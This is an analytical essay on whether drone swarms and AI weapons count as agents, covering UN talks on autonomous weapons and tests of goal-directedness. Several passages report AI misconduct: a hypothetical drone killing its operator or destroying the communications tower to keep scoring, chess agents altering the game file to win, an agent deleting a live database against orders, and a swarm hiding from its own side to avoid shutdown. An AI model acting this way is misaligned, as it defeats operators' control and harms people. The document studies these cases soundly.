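
### Explaining the swarm as one actor

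In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent when we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The group needs no leader, as with a school of fish avoiding a predator, and its members may have different objectives, as buyers and sellers in a market do.

This fits the survey drones quite well. Someone who has never seen the code but supposes that the group "wants" all three areas photographed quickly will predict that drone 1 takes over B. With a hundred drones, this may be the only practical way for someone on the ground to predict what the group will do. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how the rules of individual robots relate to the behaviour of the group.

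The guess can fail, however. Suppose drones fly along a straight road at one kilometre a minute. Drone 2 is at kilometre 0, area A at kilometre 2, drone 1 at kilometre 3 and area B at kilometre 5. A group that wanted to finish quickly would send drone 2 to A and drone 1 to B, and both would arrive at minute 2. But if the drones auction A first, drone 1 wins it with a bid of 1. It then wins B as well, because it can get there at minute 4 and drone 2 only at minute 5. The job therefore takes twice as long as it would if the drones split the areas. Someone who knew the bidding rule could predict this result, but someone who assumed the group wanted to finish quickly would get it wrong.

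People make worse plans than this and are still agents, so one bad allocation doesn't refute the claim that the swarm is an agent. It does show that the explanation in terms of goals is a substitute for the rule, useful to people who can't read the rule or work through its consequences. List's argument requires explanations that science cannot do without, not merely useful ones. Nobody can replace economists' account of a firm with a complete program for its employees, but an engineer has the complete program for the swarm and can run it in a simulator or, for three drones, work through it on paper.

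Jørgensen and colleagues also give a formal definition that makes it harder for a swarm with fixed rules to count as an agent. Roughly, a system is an agent with respect to a goal if, in every situation, it adopts a policy that serves the goal best. Almost anything could pass this test if every outcome satisfied the goal equally well, so they define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose policy differs between at least two situations.

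For example, suppose a headwind stretches the flight from A to B from 3 minutes to 10, and the program doesn't account for wind. Drone 1 will still bid 5 for B and win, then arrive at minute 12, although drone 3 could have been there at minute 8. The wind mattered for the goal, but the bidding rule stayed the same. If that rule is the swarm's policy, the swarm is not a non-trivial agent. One could avoid this conclusion by treating the allocation itself, such as sending drone 1 to B, as the policy, because the allocation does vary with the flight times the drones have stored. As with the matchbox machine, whether the swarm counts as an agent depends partly on how one describes it.

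Under the same definition, the whole joint training set-up may be a better candidate for a non-trivial agent than the frozen swarm it produces, because the learning algorithm would adapt the networks if the developers added wind to the simulator. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a simple learning system with an actor trained to score well with a critic, and a critic trained to predict rewards accurately. Neither part has the goal of maximising the reward, but together they effectively act to maximise it. The whole therefore has a goal that no part has, but for a swarm that is trained and then frozen, the learning process ended in the laboratory.

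Another objection is that people outside the swarm supplied both the goal and the bidding rule. This objection is weak on its own, because founders also write a company's charter, and List's three conditions don't specify where goals must come from. But directors can amend a charter when it stops making sense, whereas the survey drones have no procedure for dropping the task or choosing another, so they will go on auctioning B after the flood has drained away.

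### Emergence and the observer

Emergent behaviour, such as the repair of the survey plan, is a large part of why people are tempted to see an agent in a swarm. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) argues that whether people see emergence, or even a swarm, depends on what they know. It compares more than 75,000 rubber ducks floating down a river in Chicago, a light show in which drones form a bird, and a flock of starlings. Most people say the ducks are not a swarm and the starlings are. People disagree about the light show because engineers tend to look at the result and biologists at the process behind it.

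Vega and Nowzari divide emergence into the standard categories of nominal, weak and strong. Emergence is nominal if it is clear how the parts produce the whole, as in a clock. It is weak if the whole plainly comes from the parts but the interactions are hard to follow, as in a flock of starlings. It would be strong if the whole could not be reduced to its parts at all, and their example is consciousness arising from neurons.

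The repaired survey plan is nominal emergence to someone who has worked through the bids and weak emergence to the observer on the hill. The drones are the same in both cases, so the difference cannot lie in their agency. Going from three drones to 103 makes the interactions hard for anyone to follow, but it only adds more of the same calculation. Strong emergence would be a better argument for agency, but nothing in these coordination methods suggests it, because a simulator that runs the individual programs together can in principle reproduce the pattern.

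The swarm could be predictable and still be an agent, since people are sometimes entirely predictable. But the fact that nobody planned the swarm's behaviour is not evidence that the swarm planned it.

A swarm can look like a single organism without being an agent. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a "collective stance", which means viewing a whole group, such as the human species, as a single organism. The survey also calls collective intentionality problematic. Biologists may find it useful to treat humanity as one organism without concluding that humanity has intentions.

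### Central and distributed control

Roper mentioned the lack of a leader as one of the remarkable things about Perdix, and a leaderless swarm can seem to have a mind of its own. One can test this impression by changing who runs the auction. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a centralised arrangement, in which one robot receives the human command and assigns tasks to the others; a hierarchy with several squad leaders; and decentralised arrangements, in which people address the swarm as a whole and the robots work out the details.

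Suppose drone 3 collects the flight times and does all the calculations for the survey. It will still send drone 1 to A, drone 2 to B and itself to C, and then send drone 1 on to B after drone 2 fails. The two versions look identical from the hill. Even shooting down the leader may not reveal the difference, because designers can make leadership pass automatically to another drone, such as the one with the lowest tail number. If agency depends only on what the group does, either both versions have it or neither does.

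The two versions behave differently when the radio fails. Suppose drones 1 and 3 lose contact with each other just after drone 2 fails. With distributed control, each treats the other as lost and holds an auction in which it is the only bidder. Both will eventually fly to B, with separate and contradictory records of who is doing what. The group then has no shared representation of the situation, so it fails List's first condition. With central control, drone 3 keeps the only plan, and a drone that loses contact can wait for instructions or go home. The leaderless version is less unified in this respect, even though it looks more like a creature with a mind of its own.

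If one drone stores the record and does the calculating for the others, that drone looks like a better candidate for the agent than the whole swarm, and the others look like its limbs. Central control can therefore change which object one would call an agent, but it doesn't make that object more of an agent. Few people would call the Olympic light show an agent just because it had a central computer.

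The choice between a centralised and a decentralised swarm matters more for practical control than for agency. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli judge centralised swarms more predictable but easier to disable than decentralised ones. A military buyer has to weigh these properties even if the two designs do not differ in agency.

### The crew and the swarm

All this assumes that the group consists only of drones. A US Army research alliance has described its aim as "swarms of humans and robots" operating as one team, and even an ordinary swarm has people who launch it, set its task and may call it back. The military unit as a whole, including its crew, is a much better candidate for a group agent than the drones alone. Its members can obey or refuse orders, its officers can speak for it, and it can make commitments and be criticised for breaking them. The swarm is part of the unit's equipment, although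 it can rearrange itself.

Where one draws the boundary affects who answers for harm. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no one was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. Theorists of group agency often conclude that the company itself should be held responsible, as well as its staff. This is workable because a court or regulator can take away a company's assets and operating permits.

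List thinks some AI systems might one day bear responsibility in a similar way, but only if they were moral agents, which requires far more than the three conditions for intentional agency. Until then, List wants regulators to permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if an arrangement transfers liability to someone else. A swarm that compares arrival times is far from being a moral agent, and it has no assets to confiscate except the drones. Even if it counts as an agent in List's thin sense, an army, a government or a manufacturer would have to be liable for its mistakes.

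## The difference between pursuing a goal and setting one

Many systems would fall somewhere between the survey drones, which have no way to drop their task, and a company, whose directors can change what it is for. A contrast between pursuing a goal and setting one is too coarse to describe them, so the table divides the difference into five steps, using the radar-hunting swarm as the example.

| Step | What the swarm would do | How far real systems have got |
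|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose among objects that match a fixed target profile | Detect two radars with the stored signature and attack the nearer one | In service for decades |
| 2. Choose intermediate goals to reach a given end | Send a drone to check a doubtful signal from another angle before attacking | Tested in swarms; in service in simple forms |
| 3. Alter the criteria through online learning | Adjust the stored signature after each encounter until it accepts signals it would have ignored at launch | Seen in civilian software; no weapon in service publicly known to do it |
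| 4. Change the mission | Give up on radars and attack supply lorries | No weapon publicly known to do it |
| 5. Adopt an end no one supplied | Hide from its own side to avoid being switched off, though this helps with none of its tasks | Imagined only |

The Phalanx naval gun has evaluated incoming threats by itself since 1980. The best public evidence of drones dividing a task among themselves still comes from trials such as the Perdix flights of 2016, in which people chose the missions and the drones worked out which of them flew where.

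Engineers know how to build systems that reach step three. The chatbot that picked up extremist statements from the public was one. No government has publicly described a weapon in service that rewrites its own target profile, though a government that had one might well keep it secret. France's 2016 description of a weapon that selects targets independently of its programmed criteria starts at this step. Step three also causes legal reviewers the most trouble.

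Step four is easy to confuse with a branch in the program. Suppose the crew orders the swarm to hunt radars for an hour, then circle the airfield and relay radio messages. The swarm changes missions at minute 61, but people wrote both missions and the rule for switching between them. It would reach step four only if it stopped hunting radars to do something its orders did not provide for.

A system need not go through the steps in order. A language model whose network is fixed after release does not learn online, but it can still switch to a different task halfway through a job. A weapon directed by such a model could change its mission even if its makers had fixed all its rules before launch.

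### Autonomy over means and autonomy over goals

In 1995 the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished autonomy over means from autonomy over goals, which helps to sort these steps. A system with autonomy over means receives a goal from someone else and works out how to achieve it, including any subgoals. A system with autonomy over goals has goals of its own, and adopts someone else's only if doing so serves one of them. A plumber, for example, mends a stranger's sink to earn money and can refuse the job if the pay is too low. The swarm hunts whatever signature its crew loads and has no goal of its own that could give it a reason to refuse.

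Steps one and two need only autonomy over means, while step five needs autonomy over goals. Step three could involve either. Suppose a tank-hunting drone learns over the winter to recognise tanks under snow. Its criteria have changed, but it has only become better at the job its crew gave it. If the same learning drifts until the drone attacks snow-covered tractors, the crew might think it has acquired a new goal. But the learning rule worked the same way both times, and the two changes differ only in whether they suited what the crew wanted.

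A 2016 essay in The Conversation draws a similar line for weapons, between the *firing loop*, in which a weapon selects and engages targets, and the *policy loop*, in which a person or a machine makes the targeting rules. With an anti-tank mine, people are out of the firing loop because they cannot stop it from going off, but they are in the policy loop because they decided what should set it off. The essay accepts some weapons that take humans out of the firing loop, but calls for a complete ban on taking humans out of the policy loop.

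Such a ban would clearly apply at step three, where a machine starts rewriting rules that people made. Its effect at step two is less clear. The author's main worry is a machine that devises its own rules about "who, how and where to fight". A swarm that divides up its own search area already decides where to fight, and partly how, while people still decide whom to fight. Treating all three decisions alike would ban some quite ordinary planning software.

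### When a new means looks like a new mission

Military orders have layers, and an end at one level is a means at the next. The swarm destroys radars so that transport aircraft can cross a valley, and the aircraft cross it to bring fuel to a garrison. If the aircraft turn back because of fog, a swarm whose program included the purpose of the attack might call it off. The swarm would have changed its mission if people had ordered it only to destroy the radars, but if they had given it the wider purpose as its goal, it would only have dropped a means that no longer helped. One therefore can't place a system on step two or step four without specifying which goal people gave it.

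Step two can also produce behaviour that looks just like step four. Suppose the software's goal is to silence the radars, and it can choose any intermediate goals that help. The radars run on diesel generators, so the swarm leaves the hilltop and burns the lorries that bring the diesel. The drivers would probably conclude that the swarm had switched from hunting radars to hunting lorries. But it would have left the lorries alone if the radars had run on mains electricity, and it will stop attacking them once the radars go quiet.

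The original swarm could not do this, because its stored signature describes what it should destroy and rules out everything else. Designers who replace the signature with a desired result, such as silent radars, lose those limits unless they write them in separately. They may not realise how many limits they had been taking for granted.

### The rogue drone

The best-known story about a weapon turning on its own side depends on an omission in how the weapon was scored. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on every attack. When the operator forbade some attacks, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. The trainers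 then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower the operator used to call off attacks.

The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, but one can still check its logic.

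Suppose there are five missile sites, each worth 10 points, and the operator forbids attacks on two of them. The trainers later set the penalty for killing the operator at 100 points.

| What the drone does | Sites destroyed | Points before the penalty | Points after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Kills the operator | 5 | 50 | −50 |
| Destroys the tower | 5 | 50 | 50 |

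Before the trainers add the penalty, killing the operator and destroying the tower both earn 20 points more than obedience. Afterwards, only destroying the tower does. The drone takes whichever course earns the most points, and it would attack the operator or the tower only because they keep it from attacking two more sites. The imagined drone is therefore on step two, since it pursues a fixed reward by means that nobody wanted. Only the trainers change the goal, when they add the penalty.

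Whether the drone is pursuing a goal it was given or one it set itself affects the remedy. If the trainers had given points only for sites that the operator had approved, destroying the tower would have earned the drone nothing extra. A drone with its own goal would be harder to correct, because the trainers' points would influence it only as far as they served that goal. The story also assumes that a drone trained with points ends up pursuing points, but training can produce goals that differ from the intended ones.

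General-purpose AI agents have overstepped in less dramatic ways. In early 2025, Palisade Research asked language-model agents to beat a strong chess engine, and some tried to win by altering the file that stored the position. That July, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to make no changes. The chess agents, at least, were still pursuing the win that Palisade had asked for.

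### Orders in ordinary language

The swarm does not have to interpret its stored signature. A language model appeals to commanders partly because it accepts orders in ordinary language, but such orders are rarely complete. Given the order "Keep the eastern road closed until dawn," the model has to choose specific tasks before any drone takes off. It could direct the drones to attack military vehicles on the road, to stop everything that moves, including ambulances, or to destroy the bridge, which would close the road for several months.

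These are three different results, not three ways of achieving one, and the commander did not specify which to bring about. By choosing one, the model decides part of the goal as well as the means, which is more than step two requires. The choice still falls short of step four, because the order never contained a complete mission for the model to replace.

Staff officers fill similar gaps, but they usually know why the commander wants the road closed, and they can ask. A model can also query the commander or present its interpretation as a list of tasks to approve. If the commander reads the list properly, approving it would make the completed goal the commander's own. But people tend to accept what a machine proposes. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS asked states to prevent and mitigate this tendency, known as automation bias. A tired officer who approves forty plans in a night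 may authorise a goal without having thought about it.

Armed forces have begun to use such models. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a contract with Scale AI for Thunderforge, a programme that uses AI agents to help staff draft and compare operational plans. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in its war on Iran and, according to the Wall Street Journal, in the operation that seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. These accounts do not show that a language model has passed tasks directly to weapons.

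Companies and governments are already arguing about that possibility. Anthropic prohibits using Claude in fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. When it refused to change its rules in early 2026, the US government designated it a "supply chain risk". OpenAI then announced an agreement with the Pentagon. According to the alleged wording that Varella quotes, OpenAI's system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

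The strength of this limit depends on what those rules require. At the UN talks in March 2026, the US delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It is also unclear what "independently" excludes. A model that expands a commander's one-line order into forty tasks may determine most of what the weapons do, even though it is not acting without a human.

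### The UN provision on mission parameters

In their December 2025 draft, the UN experts addressed changes of mission without mentioning agency. They asked states to ensure that a weapon could not "significantly" modify its own mission parameters "without human intervention", whether by learning during the operation or in any other way. This wording would still allow steps one and two.

The draft did not define "mission parameters", so it was unclear whether it covered a weapon that altered only its target profile. The version that states considered before their final session seems to have been clearer. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty's statement to the September meeting, described it as an assurance that only a human could change the target and mission parameters. On that reading, the provision covers step three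 as well as step four.

Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants at an online consultation in January were already concerned about the word "significantly". The word implies that a weapon may make smaller changes by itself, but the draft gave no way to tell which changes are small. Extending a search by two minutes is presumably insignificant, and extending it by two kilometres might be too, but not if the added area includes a town.

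By the final week of talks, the wording had changed to say that mission parameters could not be "substantially modified" unless a human executed or authorised the change, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript of the United Arab Emirates delegate reading it out. The chair's draft of 3 September replaced "substantially" with "material" because he thought "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript of his presentation. Lawyers may be more comfortable with "material", but it leaves the same doubt about the two kilometres.

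The reference to authorisation probably matters more than the choice of adverb. "Human intervention" suggests that someone acts at the time, whereas a person can authorise a change hours or weeks ahead. Belgium's delegate saw a different gap, which was that the weapon might propose a new mission and an employee of the manufacturer might approve it. Belgium therefore wanted the wording to require "a human operating the system".

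Other states considered the provision too strict. China feared that it would require constant human control, and the US saw practical and legal problems with it. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate humanitarian law, since lawful updates might happen within preset limits with no person involved at the time. Under Israel's wording, a swarm could apparently replace its own mission, as long as the new one was lawful.

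A rule that stops a weapon from changing its mission might also stop it from calling off an attack, which is a good argument for some flexibility. Finland's delegate observed that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer abort an attack, but that an autonomous weapon's onboard software might still do so. Drafters could let a weapon narrow its mission by itself but not widen it. A swarm could then spare a radar beside a school, but could not attack a lorry instead.

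The provision had become paragraph 36(d) by the evening of 4 September, when the group adopted its report. That day, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that Turkey understood the paragraph not to rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation".

Navigation is a clear case of step two. Self-protection is harder to classify, because a drone that fires back at a gun crew attacks something outside its original target profile. Turkey's reading would allow this if a human had authorised self-protection in advance. A commander could also authorise a swarm to weaken the enemy's supplies anywhere in a province. The swarm could then attack lorries, then fuel depots, then railway bridges without modifying its parameters. The provision therefore restrains a weapon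 only as much as the original parameters do, and a vague order to a language model might restrain it very little.

States also disagreed about whether they would have to apply the measure. Israel saw all the control measures on the list as practical tools for particular circumstances, and Australia could not accept wording that required them in every case. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the measures essential, and during the talks its delegate described them as a minimum that states could not treat as optional. Norway's delegate praised the chair's opening words for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording may have helped states to agree, but it gives weapons designers little guidance.

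### Whether anyone sets their own goals

Even people probably do not reach step five. They get their goals from appetite, parents, schools and advertising. A woman who becomes a doctor because her grandmother died young did not create that goal from nothing. If a goal is someone's own only when nothing outside that person supplied it, no human has ever had a goal of their own, and it would be odd to demand one from a machine.

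People can revise their goals. A conscript may go to war willingly, see what his unit does in a village, and desert. He learned his ideas about decency from other people, but none of them told him to desert. He decided to by weighing one of his commitments against another. The difference between pursuing a goal and setting one may therefore lie in the power to revise goals, wherever they came from. This fits Castelfranchi's distinction, which depends on whether a system adopts other people's goals to serve its own, not on how it got its own goals.

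Engineers could build a limited version of this power by giving the swarm three weighted goals (destroy radars, spare civilians and preserve drones) and letting it abandon the attack when the second and third outweigh the first. If the swarm abandons an attack over a crowded market, it has in a sense revised its mission, but it cannot revise the weights that determine when it does so.

Asking *which* goals a system can revise is therefore more informative than asking whether it can revise any. The survey drones can revise none, and the weighted swarm can revise its mission but not the values behind it. People can perhaps revise any of their goals, although nobody questions all of them at once. A fanatic who never reconsiders his cause is still an agent in the everyday sense. One could reply that he is able to revise his cause but never does. That seems true of most fanatics, but it means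 that behaviour alone may not reveal whether the ability is there.

Language models are harder to classify than the weighted swarm. A model asked to close the road might object that the bridge also carries the town's water main, though no engineer listed water mains as a reason to spare a bridge. It may be weighing reasons or reproducing the sort of objection people tend to write. Either way, its objection could lead to a different mission. After the weighted swarm abandons an attack, investigators can look up the weights and find out who set them. If a language model replaced one mission with another, they would find the original order, a network of billions of numbers, and a new plan that no person had written.

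## What testing can show

An inspector who can't interpret the billions of numbers inside a system can still run it and observe what it does. Such tests provide fairly good evidence that the system pursues some result, weaker evidence of which result it pursues, and almost no evidence of who or what set that result as its goal.

### Machines that pass the same tests

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine in a sealed box by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. His paper "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would give the same outputs but behave differently in a further experiment.

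Suppose a tester gives the gun at the gate 1,000 readings, and it follows its seven-row table every time. A second gun could contain the same table plus a counter that makes it ignore the line across the road from reading 1,001 onwards. Both guns would behave identically in the test, and a longer test would reveal the counter only if it took effect before the test ended.

Moore also showed that testers can identify a machine with a finite experiment if they know the largest number of states it could have and it can get from any state to any other. The experiment won't reveal differences that never affect the machine's outputs. The second gun needs about a thousand extra states for its counter, so a tester who knew that the box had room for only ten could rule out that gun. But a weapon's computer has room for far more than ten, and the experiment could take too long to carry out.

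Even if a machine behaved exactly like an agent, that might not settle whether it is one. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could talk like an intelligent person without having any intelligence. He imagines programmers writing down every sensible conversation that people could type in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies. He extends the argument to robots. If a robot's sensors can register only finitely many inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of them.

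Block thinks a programmed machine could be intelligent. If engineers gave it general methods of learning and solving problems, he thinks its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if their parents worked hard to produce it. For him, the question is whether the machine worked out its response or someone entered it in advance. The survey drones worked out their repaired plan, although they used an auction, which is a very modest method of solving problems.

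In practice, testers can rule out Block's list because it would be too large to store. Even for the gun at the gate, no computer could hold a separate entry for every sequence of readings that might arrive in one minute. If testers pick sequences at random and the gun handles nearly all of them correctly, it must be using a more compact rule, though that rule may be only seven rows long. Block also mentions a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because a person is at the other end. A drone may likewise seem to plan because a human operator is directing it, and testers can check this by cutting its link to the operator.

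### Changing what an action does

Testers can learn more by changing the consequences of the system's actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

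The main example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25% of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it goes left, its chance is 30%. If an experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, going left gives it the 70% chance. A mouse that is after the cheese should switch to going left once it has had enough tries to notice the change. If it keeps going right, its earlier success was probably not due to pursuing the cheese.

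The headwind that delayed the survey drones was such a change, and a tester could reproduce it in a simulator. Drone 3 would then cover area B for the failed drone 2 faster than drone 1 would, so a group that pursues quick coverage should send drone 3.

| System | With no retraining or reprogramming | With retraining or reprogramming |
|---|---|---|
| Auction that ignores wind | Sends drone 1 | Sends drone 3 once engineers correct the bids |
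| Auction that measures wind and recalculates flight times | Sends drone 3 | No change needed |
| Frozen network trained in still air | Probably sends drone 1 | Sends drone 3 if retraining succeeds |
| Network that learns in flight | Sends drone 1 at first, perhaps drone 3 after many flights | May switch sooner |

Whether a system passes the test depends on what the tester allows between runs, as Kenton and colleagues accept. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it as before, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, a frozen policy generally fails the test, while the training process that produced it passes. A report that a weapon "adapted" is not very informative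 unless it specifies whether anyone retrained the weapon and whether its sensors could detect the change.

Another experiment can test whether a system pursues something as a means or as an end. Kenton and colleagues describe a procedure in which the experimenter cuts the connection between a thing and its later effects, then checks whether the system still responds to changes in that thing. The tester can apply this to the swarm that burned diesel lorries to silence radars by switching the simulated radars to mains electricity, so that burning the lorries no longer silences them. If the swarm then ignores the lorries, destroying them was only a means. If it keeps attacking them, destroying lorries may have become an end, or the software may have failed to register the change.

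The method can't determine whether a swarm is one agent or many. When a person and a robot assistant share the same objective, it wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent, and it would presumably do the same to drones trained on one group score. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model leaves out the safe passage of transport aircraft, which was the reason for silencing the radars, silencing them will appear to be the final goal.

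### Comparing "agent" and "device"

A tester can also compare how well two explanations predict a system's behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call a system a *device* if it is best described as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if it is best described by a goal that it pursues. They compare the two hypotheses using Bayes' rule, which multiplies their prior odds by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the observed behaviour under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

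Suppose a tester blocks a ground robot's usual route to a charging station in five different ways, and the robot finds a way round each time. Suppose also that its chance of getting round any one obstacle is 0.75 if it is pursuing the charging station and 0.25 if it only has fixed responses to what is in front of it. Each success then multiplies the odds that it is pursuing the station by 3, and five independent successes multiply them by 3⁵ = 243. If the tester started with odds of 1 to 100, they are now 2.43 to 1, a probability of about 71%.

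This conclusion is fragile. If the robot had failed once in the five attempts, the ratio would have been 27 instead of 243, and the odds would still be nearly 4 to 1 against a goal. The result also depends on the odds the tester starts with. Orseau and colleagues start from even odds, which would make a goal about 99.6% likely after five successes. The successes also have to be independent. If all five obstacles are walls with a gap on the right, a robot that always turns right at a wall will get past them all. Five successes would then be little more evidence of a goal than one, and the odds would rise only to about 3 to 100.

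Orseau and colleagues tried their method on paths through a small simulated maze with four coloured balloons as possible goals. A device in their model chooses its move from what is in front of it and the direction it last moved, much like the table for the gun at the gate. Their results match most people's intuitions:

- A system that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device.
- One that went straight to a balloon was an agent, at odds of more than 900 to 1.
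- One that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was also an agent, and with even more confidence, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

One path headed first for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. If the observer allowed for changes of goal, the agent explanation was overwhelmingly better. If the observer did not, the path looked like a very inefficient way to reach any single balloon, and the device explanation was better. So a system that changes its mission halfway through a test may look less like an agent to a tester who has not considered that possibility.

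The method compares how simply a system can be described as an agent and as a mechanism, so a program that no longer changes can still count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues cite the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network reacts to each position without searching ahead, but describing it mechanically requires an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

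### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn a similar idea into a score. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. Their model of a goal-pursuing system allows for any level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible, so a clumsy system can still get a positive score.

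In their simplest example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives its actual moves an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

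A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its choices are just as predictable from the position of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give it a negative score instead. The score is zero for any goal that the system's actions can't affect, and lower for goals that are easy to achieve, because success is then weaker evidence that the system was trying. They confirmed this in a simulated grid beside a cliff, where they enlarged the target area from one square to four and the score for reaching it fell.

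Final goals are hard to tell from intermediate ones using one measure of goal-directedness. If a system can affect a distant result only through some intermediate step, a theorem shows that it will score at least as high for the step as for the result. For example, if a swarm can help transport aircraft only by silencing radars, its score for silencing radars will be at least as high as its score for getting the aircraft through. A tester can't tell from these scores which of the two the swarm is ultimately pursuing, but might find out with an experiment in which silencing radars no longer helps the aircraft.

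Testers also can't calculate the measure from a recording of a system's behaviour, because they have to run various policies in its environment. The score depends heavily on which results they choose to examine. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the "goal" is to take the actions it takes. A system that strongly pursues something the testers didn't think to measure may get a low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not as evidence that it is absent.

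### A hand-written planner passes too

An ordinary route planner can do well on all these tests. Suppose a programmer gives the robot a map, the location of the charging station and a standard method for finding the shortest path. Whenever the robot meets an obstacle, it adds the obstacle to the map and recalculates the path, so it will get round all five. If a tester swaps its left and right wheels, the robot will correct its steering and still arrive, provided the programmer has included a routine that compares each movement with the command that caused it. Its score for goal-directedness will be close to the maximum, because the location of the charging station predicts nearly every turn.

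One could object that the planner has not changed its policy, since its complete mapping from sensor readings and stored maps to actions stayed the same throughout. The same ambiguity made the matchbox machine an agent under one description and not under another. A tester who sees only the robot's movements cannot choose between the descriptions.

The tests would give the same results if the robot had learned its method by trial and error, or if it had somehow decided for itself that it wanted to be at the charging station. They can show that the robot is pursuing a goal, but not where the goal came from. Of the five steps towards goal-setting, a good result is compatible with the second, which needs only a planner and a goal that someone else entered.

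### One behaviour, many possible goals

Testers who are satisfied that a system pursues a goal still have to work out which one, because any behaviour is compatible with many goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that one can describe even a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. A classic result about inferring rewards from behaviour is that a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because a system that is indifferent to all outcomes has no reason to act differently.

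Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour isn't enough to identify its goals if the system may make mistakes. An observer has to infer both the goals and how well the system plans, but sees only the behaviour they produce together.

Observers can't work out what a system wants from its behaviour alone. They also need an assumption about how well it plans, which the behaviour can't provide. For example, a delivery drone that always takes a longer route round a certain hill might want to deliver quickly but plan badly, or it might plan perfectly and want to avoid the hill. It might even want to fly over the hill but be so bad at planning that it always does the opposite of what it wants. All three explanations predict the same flights. Armstrong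 and Mindermann showed that odd explanations of this kind can be about as simple as the true one, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule them out.

The CoinRun experiment shows how this can mislead developers. CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles, and the only reward is for getting a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so going for the coin looked the same as going to the end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

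Success rates alone can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment, in which a program trained on 100,000 levels got the relocated coin 59.13% of the time. A baseline program got it almost as often, 55.50% of the time. The trained program may have been slightly better at avoiding monsters and lava, and may have picked up most of its coins only because they were on its way.

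More varied training largely solved the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that moving the coin around within the last fifth of each level was enough to train a program to go for the coin wherever it was. But the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate. If engineers train survey drones only on floods in valleys, the drones may learn to photograph low ground instead of floods, and nobody will notice until a burst reservoir floods a hillside.

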